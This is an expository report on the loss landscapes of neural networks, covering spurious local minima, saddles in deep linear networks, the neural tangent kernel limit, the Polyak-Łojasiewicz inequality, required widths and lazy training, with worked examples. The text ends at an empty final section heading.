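# Local Minima in Finite-Width Neural Networks and the Infinite-Width Kernel Limit

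## What is a loss landscape, and why is a neural network's non-convex?

A neural network's loss is a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The loss landscape is this loss as a function of all the network's weights, the numbers that training changes. Each setting of the weights is a point in the landscape, and the loss is the height at that point. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each step depends only on the slope at the current point, so the method can stop in a hollow well above the lowest point of the landscape.

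Researchers have long worried about local minima. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, quote Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's complaint that neural network enthusiasts wrote as though getting trapped were rarely a serious problem. Complexity theory gave some support to this worry, since finding the global minimum of an arbitrary non-convex function is NP-complete and training even a very simple network is NP-hard. For years many researchers preferred models that they could fit by convex optimisation. Yet large networks usually train well. To explain why, some theorists study the loss landscape of finite-width networks, while others let the width go to infinity. In the infinite-width limit described by the neural tangent kernel, training behaves like fitting a linear model.

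### The network and its loss

Most of the theory of finite landscapes concerns networks with one hidden layer. The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the m neurons in the hidden layer has its own weight vector w_j, multiplies it with the input, and passes the result through an activation function, here the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The output is a weighted sum:

f(x) = a_1 ReLU(w_1·x) + … + a_m ReLU(w_m·x)

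The number m is the width. Theorists often fix every output weight a_j at 1 and train only the vectors w_j.

Given N training examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i, the empirical loss is the average squared error, with a factor of one half for convenience:

L = (1/2N) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)²

The population loss replaces the average over the sample with the expectation over the input distribution, ½ E[(f(x) − y)²]. Practitioners can only minimise the empirical loss. Theorists often prefer the population loss because it does not depend on a particular sample and, with Gaussian inputs, they can write it as an explicit formula. It is also smoother, because averaging over Gaussian inputs removes the kinks that the ReLU creates in the empirical loss, except where a neuron's weight vector is zero.

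A population loss needs a rule that supplies the labels. In the teacher-student problem, the rule is a network with k neurons and fixed weights, called the teacher, and the network being trained is the student. A student with m ≥ k neurons can copy the teacher and set its spare neurons to zero, so the lowest possible loss is zero. A local minimum in this setting is therefore spurious exactly when its loss is positive, as Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*.

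### Where gradient descent can stop

Each step of gradient descent replaces θ, the vector of all the weights, by θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, so a step from there leaves θ unchanged. It is a local minimum if no point in some neighbourhood has lower loss, and a global minimum if no point anywhere does. A spurious minimum is a local minimum that is not global. A saddle is a critical point from which the loss decreases in some direction.

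The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, helps distinguish local minima from saddles. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along different directions. A critical point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive and a strict saddle if one is negative. If none is negative but some are zero, the Hessian alone doesn't determine which it is.

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y². It has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a saddle at the origin, where the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Gradient descent reaches the saddle only if it starts exactly on the x-axis, and a random start has probability zero of landing there. The paper proves more generally that, for a twice continuously differentiable function and a small enough step, gradient descent from a random start converges to a given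 strict saddle with probability zero. The theorem doesn't cover the empirical loss of a ReLU network, which is not differentiable everywhere. It also doesn't guarantee speed, and *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) cautions that almost-sure convergence can still be slow. Even so, theorists tend to worry less about strict saddles than about spurious minima, which small downhill steps cannot escape.

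### What convexity guarantees

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. At the midpoint of two weight settings, then, the loss is at most the average of the losses at the two ends. For differentiable functions Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, derive from this the inequality

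L(θ′) ≥ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) for all θ and θ′

If the gradient at θ is zero, the last term drops out, leaving L(θ′) ≥ L(θ) for every θ′. Every critical point of a convex function is therefore a global minimum, so descent cannot get stuck anywhere else.

The squared loss is convex in the network's outputs, since it is just a sum of squared distances from the labels. If the outputs depend linearly on the weights, the loss is convex in the weights too; that is ordinary least squares. It is also what happens in a ReLU network if one freezes the hidden weights and trains only the output weights. Training the hidden weights as well breaks the linearity. The effect shows in the Hessian, which away from any creases splits into two sums:

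∇²L = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ + (1/N) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇²f(x_i)

Only the right-hand sum, which grows with the errors f(x_i) − y_i, can have a negative eigenvalue. It vanishes in a linear model because ∇²f is zero.

### Two neurons that trade places

A small example shows without calculus that the loss is not convex. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard Gaussian inputs and let the teacher be ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2). The student also has two neurons, with output weights fixed at 1, so d = m = k = 2. This is the smallest interesting case of a problem that *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies at larger sizes.

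The student has zero loss with w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1). It also has zero loss with the neurons swapped, w_1 = (0, 1) and w_2 = (1, 0), because the order of terms in a sum does not matter. If the loss were convex, the midpoint of these two settings would have zero loss too. But at the midpoint both weight vectors are (½, ½), so each neuron computes ReLU((x1 + x2)/2), and together they compute ReLU(x1 + x2).

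If both inputs are positive, teacher and student both output x1 + x2, and if both are negative they output 0. They differ only in the two quadrants where the signs are opposite. When x1 is positive and x2 is negative, the teacher outputs x1. The student outputs x1 + x2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it falls short by min(|x1|, |x2|). By symmetry, the error is the same size in the other quadrant.

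The two quadrants together have probability ½, and the sizes of the inputs are independent of their signs. The loss is therefore

½ · ½ · E[min(x1², x2²)]

The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus their distance. The sum x1² + x2² has expectation 2. In polar coordinates the distance |x1² − x2²| is r²|cos 2φ|, whose expectation is 2 · 2/π = 4/π. So E[min(x1², x2²)] = 1 − 2/π, and the loss at the midpoint is

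¼(1 − 2/π) = 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091

A network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of about 0.66 on this problem. The loss at the midpoint is well below that, but higher than at the two perfect solutions on either side.

The same number comes out of a formula on which much of the theory of these landscapes rests. For unit vectors u and v with inner product ρ,

E[ReLU(u·x) ReLU(v·x)] = (1/2π) (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ arcsin ρ + πρ/2)

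Zimmermann and colleagues trace it to a 2009 paper by Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul. Expanding the square in the population loss gives a sum of such terms, so the loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them.

The same argument applies to any number of neurons. A layer of m distinct neurons has m! orderings that compute the same function, which for m = 20 gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ points of equal loss. If the loss were convex, the average of all these points would have a loss no higher than theirs. At that average every neuron has the same weights, so the whole layer computes what a single neuron could. One neuron could then always match m, and there would be no reason to make a hidden layer wider than one neuron. Networks of practical size have the same ridges. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo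 permutation*, note that the straight line between a trained network and a reordered copy of it tends to cross a high loss barrier.

The swapped solutions are harmless because they all have the same loss, so descent does equally well whichever one it reaches. *Learning one hidden layer neural networks with landscape design* (2018) constructs a loss function that must have exponentially many isolated minima because of the reorderings, yet all of them are global. Even a function of one variable can be non-convex without having spurious minima. Garrigos and Gower give the example t² + 3 sin²(t), which bends downward around t = π/2 but whose only critical point is its minimum at zero.

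The two-neuron problem seems to be of this benign kind. *No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network*, by Wu, Luo and Lee, proves that all local minima of its population loss are global, but only for students whose weight vectors have length one. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, by Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), shows that the result does not extend to the empirical loss when the weight vectors can have any length. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, which did not restrict the lengths, gradient descent on the population loss always seemed to find a global minimum when the networks had fewer than six neurons, but spurious minima appear with six or more.

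### Deep linear networks: saddles but no spurious minima

The best understood non-convex landscapes are those of linear networks, which have no activation function. The smallest case is a network with one input and one hidden neuron, trained on one example whose input and label are both 1. Its loss, without the factor of one half, is (1 − vw)², where w is the hidden weight and v is the output weight.

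The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, and the origin halfway between them has loss 1, so the function is not convex. Its gradient is (−2w(1 − vw), −2v(1 − vw)), which is zero only at the origin and on the curve vw = 1, where the loss is zero. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the loss rises along v = −w and falls along v = w. The origin is therefore a strict saddle, and the landscape has no spurious minimum.

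Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that this picture holds for a linear network with one hidden layer no larger than the input. Until then, only simulations had supported the belief that local minima were not a serious problem. If inputs and outputs both have d components and the hidden layer has m < d neurons, the network can only produce linear maps of rank m or less. At a critical point of full rank, it takes the best unrestricted linear prediction and keeps m of its d principal directions. Keeping the m strongest gives the global minimum, which is unique up to equivalent choices of weights. Any other selection is a saddle, because gradually replacing a weaker direction with a stronger one lowers the loss. With d = 10 and m = 3, one of the 120 possible selections is optimal and the other 119 are saddles.

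Baldi and Hornik also stated, without proof, that the main features hold with more hidden layers. Baldi sketched an argument in a companion paper, *Linear Learning*. Multiplying the matrices on each side of the narrowest layer into one matrix reduces a deep network to one with a single hidden layer. Baldi also warned that there are many saddles, and that the lower ones have fewer directions of escape.

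*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) gave the first full proof that, for linear networks of any depth and widths trained with squared loss, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle, under mild conditions on the data. With two or more hidden layers, however, there are saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. For example, near the origin the function (1 − uvw)² is 1 − 2uvw plus smaller terms, so all its second derivatives vanish at the origin, yet it decreases as u = v = w increases from zero. The theorem of Lee and colleagues does not cover such saddles.

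Little of this carries over to networks used in practice. A linear network, however deep, can only compute linear functions. Kawaguchi extended the four statements to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that neurons switch on and off at random, independently of the inputs and weights, which in effect makes the network linear again. Yun and colleagues found that even the slightest nonlinearity in the activation function creates spurious minima in the empirical loss for almost all realistic datasets. The linear case still shows that descent won't necessarily fail just because a network's loss is non-convex.

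### Two meanings of "over-parameterised"

The usual remedy for a bad landscape is to add neurons, making the network "over-parameterised", a term with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In teacher-student problems, it means that the student has more neurons than the teacher (extra width, m > k) rather than the same number (matched width, m = k). Safran and Shamir use the term in this sense, so a student with only one or two extra neurons can count as over-parameterised.

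Work on the empirical loss compares the network's width with the number of training examples. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, examine the classical condition m ≥ N, under which the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. A student with m = 4 that learns from a teacher with k = 3 on N = 10,000 examples is over-parameterised relative to the teacher but very far from over-parameterised relative to the data. Photographs and text have no known teacher, so only the comparison with N makes sense for them. The population loss corresponds to an unlimited supply of examples, so there the width can only be compared with k.

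The two conditions also differ in which labels they let the network fit. A student with m ≥ k can reproduce its teacher's labels, while a network with m ≥ N can fit any labels, even random ones, provided that the inputs are distinct and each neuron has an adjustable threshold. We can construct such a fit by choosing a direction along which no two inputs coincide and setting the thresholds so that one more neuron switches on just before each successive input. We can then choose the first output weight to fit the first label, the second to fit the second label without changing the fit to the first, and so on. This shows that a perfect fit exists, but not that gradient descent will find it.

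The original papers use some letters differently from this report. Safran and Shamir write n for the student's width, which is m here, and Kawaguchi writes m for the number of examples, which is N here.

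## Why does gradient descent reach zero loss in the neural tangent kernel limit?

Even when we can write down zero-loss weights explicitly, gradient descent still has to find them. Chen (2025), in *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, points out that they can be harder to find when the network has extra layers. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how the network's outputs, rather than its weights, change during training. This helps because the squared loss is convex in the outputs.

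### From the chain rule to the kernel

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights move at the velocity −∇L(θ). For the average squared error over N examples this is

dθ/dt = −(1/N) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇f(x_i)

where ∇f(x_i) is the gradient of the output at x_i with respect to all the weights. The output at an input x changes only because the weights change, so the chain rule gives df(x)/dt = ∇f(x)·dθ/dt. Substituting the velocity,

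df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σ K(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel. If K(x, x_i) is large and positive, a step that raises the output at x_i also raises the output at x. On the training set, K becomes an N × N matrix, and the vector r of errors f(x_i) − y_i obeys

dr/dt = −(1/N) K r

The equation is exact at any width and for any model with a differentiable output. NYU Tandon's course notes *Optimizing wide networks* (2022) compare it with linear regression, where f(x) = w·x. There the gradient of the output with respect to w is x, so the entries of K are the inner products x_i·x_j and never change. In a neural network the gradient depends on the weights, so K changes during training and the equation is no longer linear.

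### Why the kernel stops changing as the width grows

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proves two theorems that remove this difficulty at infinite width. They apply to fully connected networks of any depth with standard Gaussian starting weights, in which each neuron divides its weighted sum by the square root of the number of its inputs. The first theorem is that the kernel at the random start converges to a deterministic function as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another. This limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. The second is that the kernel stays at this limit during training, over any fixed period of time.

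The second theorem assumes that the activation function has a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues did not think this assumption was strictly necessary. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022) describes later proofs by Greg Yang and Etai Littwin that cover a much wider class of networks, including recurrent networks and transformers.

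The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer. Let

f(x) = (1/√m) (a_1 ReLU(w_1·x) + … + a_m ReLU(w_m·x))

Set each output weight a_j to +1 or −1 at random and leave it there, draw the vectors w_j from a standard Gaussian, and train only these vectors. The sum has m terms of random sign and is therefore of order √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the starting output at order 1. (This factor matters as much as the width does, as the next section explains.) The gradient of the output with respect to w_j is a_j x/√m if neuron j is on at x, and zero if it is off. Hence

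K(x, x′) = (x·x′) × (the fraction of neurons that are on for both x and x′)

At initialization, the fraction of neurons that are on for both inputs is an average over m independent random neurons. By the law of large numbers, it converges as m grows to the probability that a single random neuron is on for both inputs, which is (π − φ)/2π, where φ is the angle between the inputs. This convergence is the first theorem in this small case.

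If the inputs have length 1, the weight vector w_j of neuron j moves at a speed of at most 1/√m times the average size of the errors, where m is the number of neurons. If the errors decay exponentially, w_j moves a total distance of order 1/√m. This movement changes the neuron's contribution to the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m. The initial contributions largely cancel because their signs are random, but the changes add up because gradient descent moves every neuron in the direction that reduces the error. The m changes of size 1/m therefore move the output by order 1.

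During training, the kernel changes only by order 1/√m. Its entries change only when neurons switch on or off for a training input. A neuron can switch only if w_j·x started within about 1/√m of zero, and only a fraction of order 1/√m of the neurons start that close. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Póczos and colleagues, 2018) turns this argument into a proof that covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, however long they train.

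### Solving the linear equation

With a constant K, the equation for the errors has the same solution as in linear regression, r(t) = exp(−tK/N) r(0). Jacot and colleagues write it for the whole function:

f_t = f* + exp(−tΠ)(f_0 − f*)

Here f_0 is the network's function at the start of training, f* is the target function, which equals the labels at the training inputs, and Π is the operator that maps a function g to (1/N) Σ g(x_i) K(x_i, ·). When the starting error is split into components along the eigenvectors of the matrix K, each component shrinks independently of the others, by the factor exp(−λ_i t/N) for eigenvalue λ_i.

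K is a matrix of inner products, so it has no negative eigenvalues and no component of the error can grow. If an eigenvalue is zero, the corresponding component never shrinks, because small changes to the weights do not alter the outputs in that direction to first order. If K is positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are positive, every component decays to zero and so does the loss. A constant kernel makes the equation easy to solve but does not by itself guarantee a perfect fit.

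K is not always positive definite. The output of a ReLU network without thresholds doubles when the input doubles, so if the training set contains both x and 2x with the label 1, no weights fit both examples, and K has a zero eigenvalue. Du and colleagues proved that, for their network, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite for networks with one or more hidden layers, provided that the inputs all have length 1 and the activation function is not a polynomial.

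### An example with two training inputs

Suppose the one-hidden-layer network above is trained on two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60°. In the limit, half of the neurons are on for each input and one third are on for both. Since x_1·x_2 = ½, the kernel matrix has ½ on the diagonal and 1/6 off it. Its eigenvalues are 2/3, for errors that are equal at the two inputs, and 1/3, for errors that are opposite. Dividing by N = 2 gives decay rates of 1/3 and 1/6.

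Let the labels be 2 and 0, and let both outputs start at zero. Then

f(x_1) = 2 − exp(−t/3) − exp(−t/6)

f(x_2) = exp(−t/6) − exp(−t/3)

The second output starts at its correct value of zero, but training on the first example also raises the second output, because two thirds of the neurons that are on for x_1 are also on for x_2. The second output peaks at 0.25 at about t = 4.2 and then returns to zero. The loss falls throughout, from 1 at the start to 0.077 at t = 6 and 0.009 at t = 12.

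The weights end up at a distance of √(r(0)ᵀK⁻¹r(0)) = 3 from where they started, whatever the width. With 10,000 neurons, no single weight vector moves by more than 0.045, and for a given input, fewer than 4% of the neurons start close enough to zero to switch on or off.

If the angle between the inputs is only 6°, the two rates are much further apart, at 0.49 and 0.0097, so the network takes about 50 times as long to learn the difference between the two labels as to learn their average. If the inputs coincide, the slow rate is zero. Real data also have a wide spread of rates. For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues calculated the three fastest as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078.

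The slowest components usually don't hold up training for very long. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, explain why using a pair of similar inputs. As the inputs approach each other, the smaller eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to the angle between them. But if similar inputs have similar labels, the difference between the labels shrinks too, so there is little left to learn in the slow direction. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they found that the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector is roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, except for the few largest eigenvalues. Random labels have no such pattern, so the slow directions probably matter for them.

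### The loss is still not convex in the weights

Although the outputs of a very wide network evolve as in linear regression, its loss is not convex, even close to a solution, as Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) show in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*. When a network has more weights than training examples, its perfect solutions usually form a surface, which is curved because the network is non-linear in its weights. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. A curved surface does not contain all of these lines, so the loss cannot be convex around it.

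The loss (1 − vw)² from the previous section, whose minima form the curve vw = 1, is a two-dimensional example of this. The points (1.1, 1/1.1) and (1/1.1, 1.1) both have zero loss, but at their midpoint vw is about 1.009, so the loss there is positive. The same is true of any two distinct points on the curve, however close together they are.

The general result of Liu and colleagues is that, under mild conditions on the first and second derivatives of the outputs, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a global minimum with zero loss. Their argument uses the part of the Hessian that grows with the errors. This part is zero at a perfect solution, but the errors have opposite signs on the two sides of the solution surface, so it contributes negative curvature on one side or the other. The rest of the Hessian cannot offset this in every direction, because it is zero in all but at most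 N directions. Networks with fewer weights than examples typically have isolated minima, each surrounded by a convex region, so adding weights makes the landscape less convex in this respect.

Increasing the width m weakens the negative curvature of the loss. For smooth activation functions, the second derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters shrink roughly as 1/√m within a fixed distance of initialization. But some negative curvature remains at any finite width, so a proof that gradient descent succeeds has to use something other than convexity.

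### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

The substitute is an inequality that goes back to Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz. A loss whose lowest possible value is zero satisfies it in some region if there is a number μ > 0 such that, everywhere in the region,

½ ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ L(θ)

The inequality means that the slope can be small only where the loss is small. Every critical point in the region therefore has zero loss, which rules out spurious minima and saddles. The loss can still curve downwards, and the minima can form a curved surface.

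For the squared loss L = ‖r‖²/2N, where r is the vector of residuals, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL follows from the properties of the kernel matrix K. The gradient of L is the sum of the vectors ∇f(x_i) weighted by r_i/N, so its squared length is rᵀKr/N². This is at least λ_min ‖r‖²/N², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K, so the inequality holds with μ = λ_min/N.

Gradient flow lowers the loss at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least 2μL, so L(t) ≤ exp(−2μt) L(0). The same lower bound on ‖∇L‖² implies that the weights follow a path no longer than √(2L(0)/μ). In the example with two inputs, L(0) = 1 and μ = 1/6, so this limit is about 3.5, and the weights actually move a distance of 3.

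If the inequality holds in a ball around the starting point with a radius larger than this bound, the path stays in the ball and the loss along it goes to zero, so the ball must contain a perfect solution. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this result for gradient descent with finite steps, and another for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step. They also prove that a sufficiently wide network satisfies the inequality in a ball of any chosen radius, with high probability over the random starting point. Their proof needs only that the kernel is positive definite at the start and changes little within the ball.

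The theory proves that a zero-loss solution exists near a typical starting point and that gradient descent reaches it without getting stuck in a spurious minimum. The rest of the landscape may contain any number of spurious minima, but gradient descent never goes there. This convergence doesn't require the kernel to be nearly constant. Liu and colleagues give the example of a wide network whose output passes through another non-linear function. Its kernel can change substantially during training, but if the slope of the function stays away from zero, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue does too, and gradient descent still converges exponentially.

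The argument requires at least as many weights as training examples. With fewer, K always has a zero eigenvalue, and no positive μ works for all labels. The kernel theorems therefore do not contradict the spurious minima that Safran and Shamir found, because the theorems fix the number of examples while the width grows, whereas Safran and Shamir fixed the width and studied the population loss. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as the training set grows, so more data weakens the guarantee unless the network grows too.

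### How wide is wide enough?

The theorems for finite networks put numbers on this argument. Du and colleagues consider the one-hidden-layer ReLU network described above, with inputs of length 1, no two of them parallel, and bounded labels. Let λ_0 be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error decays exponentially to zero, provided that the width is at least of order

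N⁶ / (λ_0⁴ δ³)

In the proof, small weight movement and fast-shrinking errors each guarantee the other. If no weight vector moves further than about λ_0/N², few enough neurons switch that the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ_0/2. While it does, the errors shrink so fast that no weight vector can move further than about N/(λ_0√m). If this second distance is smaller than the first, the weights never move far enough to bring the eigenvalue below λ_0/2, and the errors keep shrinking toward zero. This requires √m to be larger than about N³/λ_0², so m must be larger than about N⁶/λ_0⁴.

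An earlier theorem by Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang required more neurons for every improvement in accuracy, so it could not guarantee zero loss at any finite width. Du and colleagues proved a guarantee whose required width does not depend on the target accuracy. But that width includes a factor of N⁶, where N is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, this factor is 10¹⁸, far more neurons than any network has.

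Within weeks, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved convergence for deep ReLU networks with L layers, under both full and stochastic gradient descent. The width they require is polynomial in N, L and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. They call the landscape near initialization "almost convex", but their proof uses a lower bound on the gradient, much like the inequality above. They acknowledge that their polynomials are quite large and might not apply to practical networks, and they attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the kinks in the ReLU. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) reduced the required width for deep ReLU networks to order N⁸L¹², times factors for the number of outputs and the separation of the inputs.

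For one hidden layer, later proofs require much smaller widths. The NYU Tandon notes report widths of order N² and then N^1.5, the best bound their author knew of in 2022. They also report a bound of order N·d for data with additional structure, though its constants depend on the data and could be large. The power of N can understate the required width in other results too. In the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the width appears to grow only in proportion to N, but it also contains a factor of (1/μ)^(6L + 2), and its constants depend on N through the size of the starting error.

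The required width also depends on the loss function. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) contrasts the N⁶/λ_0⁴ width in early squared-loss theorems with a result by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky for the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. In their result, a width that grows only as a power of the logarithm of N is enough if there is a clear margin between the classes. A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, which is easier than matching N numbers exactly.

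Work from 2025 and 2026 seems to have improved the assumptions and the predicted speed more than the width:

- *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2025) proves exponential convergence at a width of order N·d, but for a special model in which the network learns to control an optimisation algorithm.
- *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) applies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz argument locally, using the smallest eigenvalue of the finite network's own kernel.
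- *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* does without the assumption that the smallest eigenvalue is positive. For deep ReLU networks whose width is polynomial in N, d and L, it shows that gradient descent can predict new data as well as classical kernel methods do.
- Marreddy and Liu replace the smallest eigenvalue in the convergence rate with a formula that uses all the eigenvalues. For a five-layer convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the old bound on the loss is almost flat, while theirs closely follows the measured curve.

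The last result explains the speed of training much better than the earlier theorems, but it still requires an enormous width. With one hidden layer, the width required by Marreddy and Liu's theorem grows as the tenth power of 1/λ_min, so an eigenvalue of 0.01 contributes a factor of 10²⁰. Yet the fully connected network in their experiments had 512 neurons per layer. Either the bounds are very loose or such networks train well for reasons outside the kernel limit, and the convergence theorems alone do not show which.

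### What still depends on the random start

Even at infinite width, two training runs do not end in the same place. Each reaches a perfect solution near its own starting point, so the final weights differ. On the training inputs the outputs agree, since both runs fit the labels. Elsewhere they generally do not. Jacot and colleagues derive the prediction at a new input x after unlimited training:

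f_∞(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + (f_0(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y_0)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, y lists the labels, and y_0 lists the network's starting outputs on the training inputs. The first term is the same in every run. It is the prediction of kernel regression, a standard method that fits the labels exactly with a weighted sum of the functions K(·, x_i). The bracketed term is what remains of the starting function after training has corrected it at the training inputs. Across random starts, this term has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and its variance does not shrink to zero as the width grows.

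How much of the starting randomness remains after training depends on where x lies. In the earlier example with two training inputs at 60°, the outputs started at zero. If they start at their usual random values instead, the mean prediction for an input of length 1 halfway between the training inputs is 1.08, and the standard deviation across starts is 0.13. For an input at right angles to both, every entry of k(x) is zero, so the prediction keeps its random starting value, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71.

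Jacot and colleagues tested the formula by training networks of width 50 and width 1,000 on four points of a circle, with ten random starts for each width. At both widths, the mean and spread of the resulting functions were close to the infinite-width prediction. If the starting output is zero everywhere, the bracket in the formula is zero, and in the kernel limit all runs make the same predictions, although their weights still differ. Pairing each neuron with a copy that has the same starting weights but the opposite output sign makes the starting output zero.

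## Is it the width or the scaling of the network that makes training behave like a linear model?

The kernel theorems let the width m grow, but they also divide the output by √m. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, separated the two effects and concluded that the scaling, rather than the width, makes training behave like that of a linear model. They call training "lazy" if the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights throughout training. Any smooth model does so for the first few steps, but they showed how to keep almost any model, whatever its size, close to the approximation until training ends.

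### A criterion for lazy training

Let h(θ) be the function that the network computes with weights θ, let θ_0 be the starting weights, and let y* be the target. On a training set, h(θ) is just the list of N outputs. Let Dh and D²h be the first and second derivatives of h with respect to the weights. The linear approximation is

h̄(θ) = h(θ_0) + Dh(θ_0)(θ − θ_0)

It is linear in the weights, though not in the inputs, and it stays accurate as long as Dh hardly changes. Training is therefore lazy if the loss falls a long way before Dh changes noticeably. To see when this happens, take one small gradient step of size η on the loss F = ½‖h(θ) − y*‖². The weights move a distance η‖∇F‖ and the loss falls by about η‖∇F‖², so

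relative fall in the loss ≈ η ‖∇F‖² / F

relative change in Dh ≤ η ‖∇F‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖

The change in Dh divided by the fall in the loss is at most F‖D²h‖ / (‖∇F‖·‖Dh‖). By the chain rule, ∇F is the transpose of Dh applied to h − y*, and its length is roughly ‖Dh‖·‖h − y*‖. Substituting this and the definition of F gives half of

κ = ‖h(θ_0) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(θ_0)‖ / ‖Dh(θ_0)‖²

If κ is much smaller than 1, training is lazy. This argument is only a sketch for a single step, but Chizat and colleagues also prove a bound for longer training. After K steps, the outputs of the network and of its linear approximation differ by at most about K²κ times the starting error, where κ is now defined using bounds on the derivatives near θ_0 instead of their values at θ_0. Training can also be lazy when κ is not small.

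Multiplying the output by a constant α multiplies both Dh and D²h by α, so κ becomes

κ_α = (1/α) · ‖αh(θ_0) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(θ_0)‖ / ‖Dh(θ_0)‖²

If the starting output is zero, the distance to the target does not depend on α, and κ shrinks exactly as 1/α. Pairing neurons as described in the previous section makes the starting output zero, as does subtracting the starting function from the network. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights can move the output to the target, and the network is almost linear in its weights over such a small change.

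### Even one neuron can be lazy

The smallest linear network from the first section shows this with only one hidden unit. Its output is vw, and its single training example has input 1 and label 1. Here Dh = (w, v) and ‖D²h‖ = 1, so κ = |1 − vw| / (v² + w²). If the weights start at v = s and w = 0, the output starts at zero and κ = 1/s².

Gradient flow keeps v² − w² constant in this network, so the weights end where vw = 1 and v² − w² = s². The network's linear approximation at initialization is sw. Training this approximation moves w to 1/s and leaves v unchanged.

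| Start s | κ | Final (v, w), network | Final (v, w), linear approximation | Kernel v² + w², start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | (10.0005, 0.1000) | (10, 0.1) | 100 and 100.02 |
| 1 | 1 | (1.272, 0.786) | (1, 1) | 1 and 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 100 | (1.0025, 0.9975) | (0.1, 10) | 0.01 and 2.00 |

The network and its approximation end in almost the same place when training starts from s = 10, but far apart when it starts from s = 0.1, and in the second case the kernel grows 200-fold. Because the output is a product of two weights, multiplying all the starting weights by λ affects κ the same way as multiplying α by λ². The same holds for a ReLU network with one hidden layer if both layers are trainable. Large starting weights can therefore also make training lazy.

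*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives a condition under which the network itself has a perfect solution close to that of its linear approximation. Let σ be the smallest singular value of Dh(θ_0), and let D be the distance that the linear approximation has to move to fit the labels. The condition is that Dh changes by at most σ/(4D) per unit of distance. Because it uses σ, it also shows whether the linear approximation can fit every label, which κ doesn't, since its formula contains only the overall size of Dh. In the example, the condition holds when s ≥ 2.

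### What width contributes

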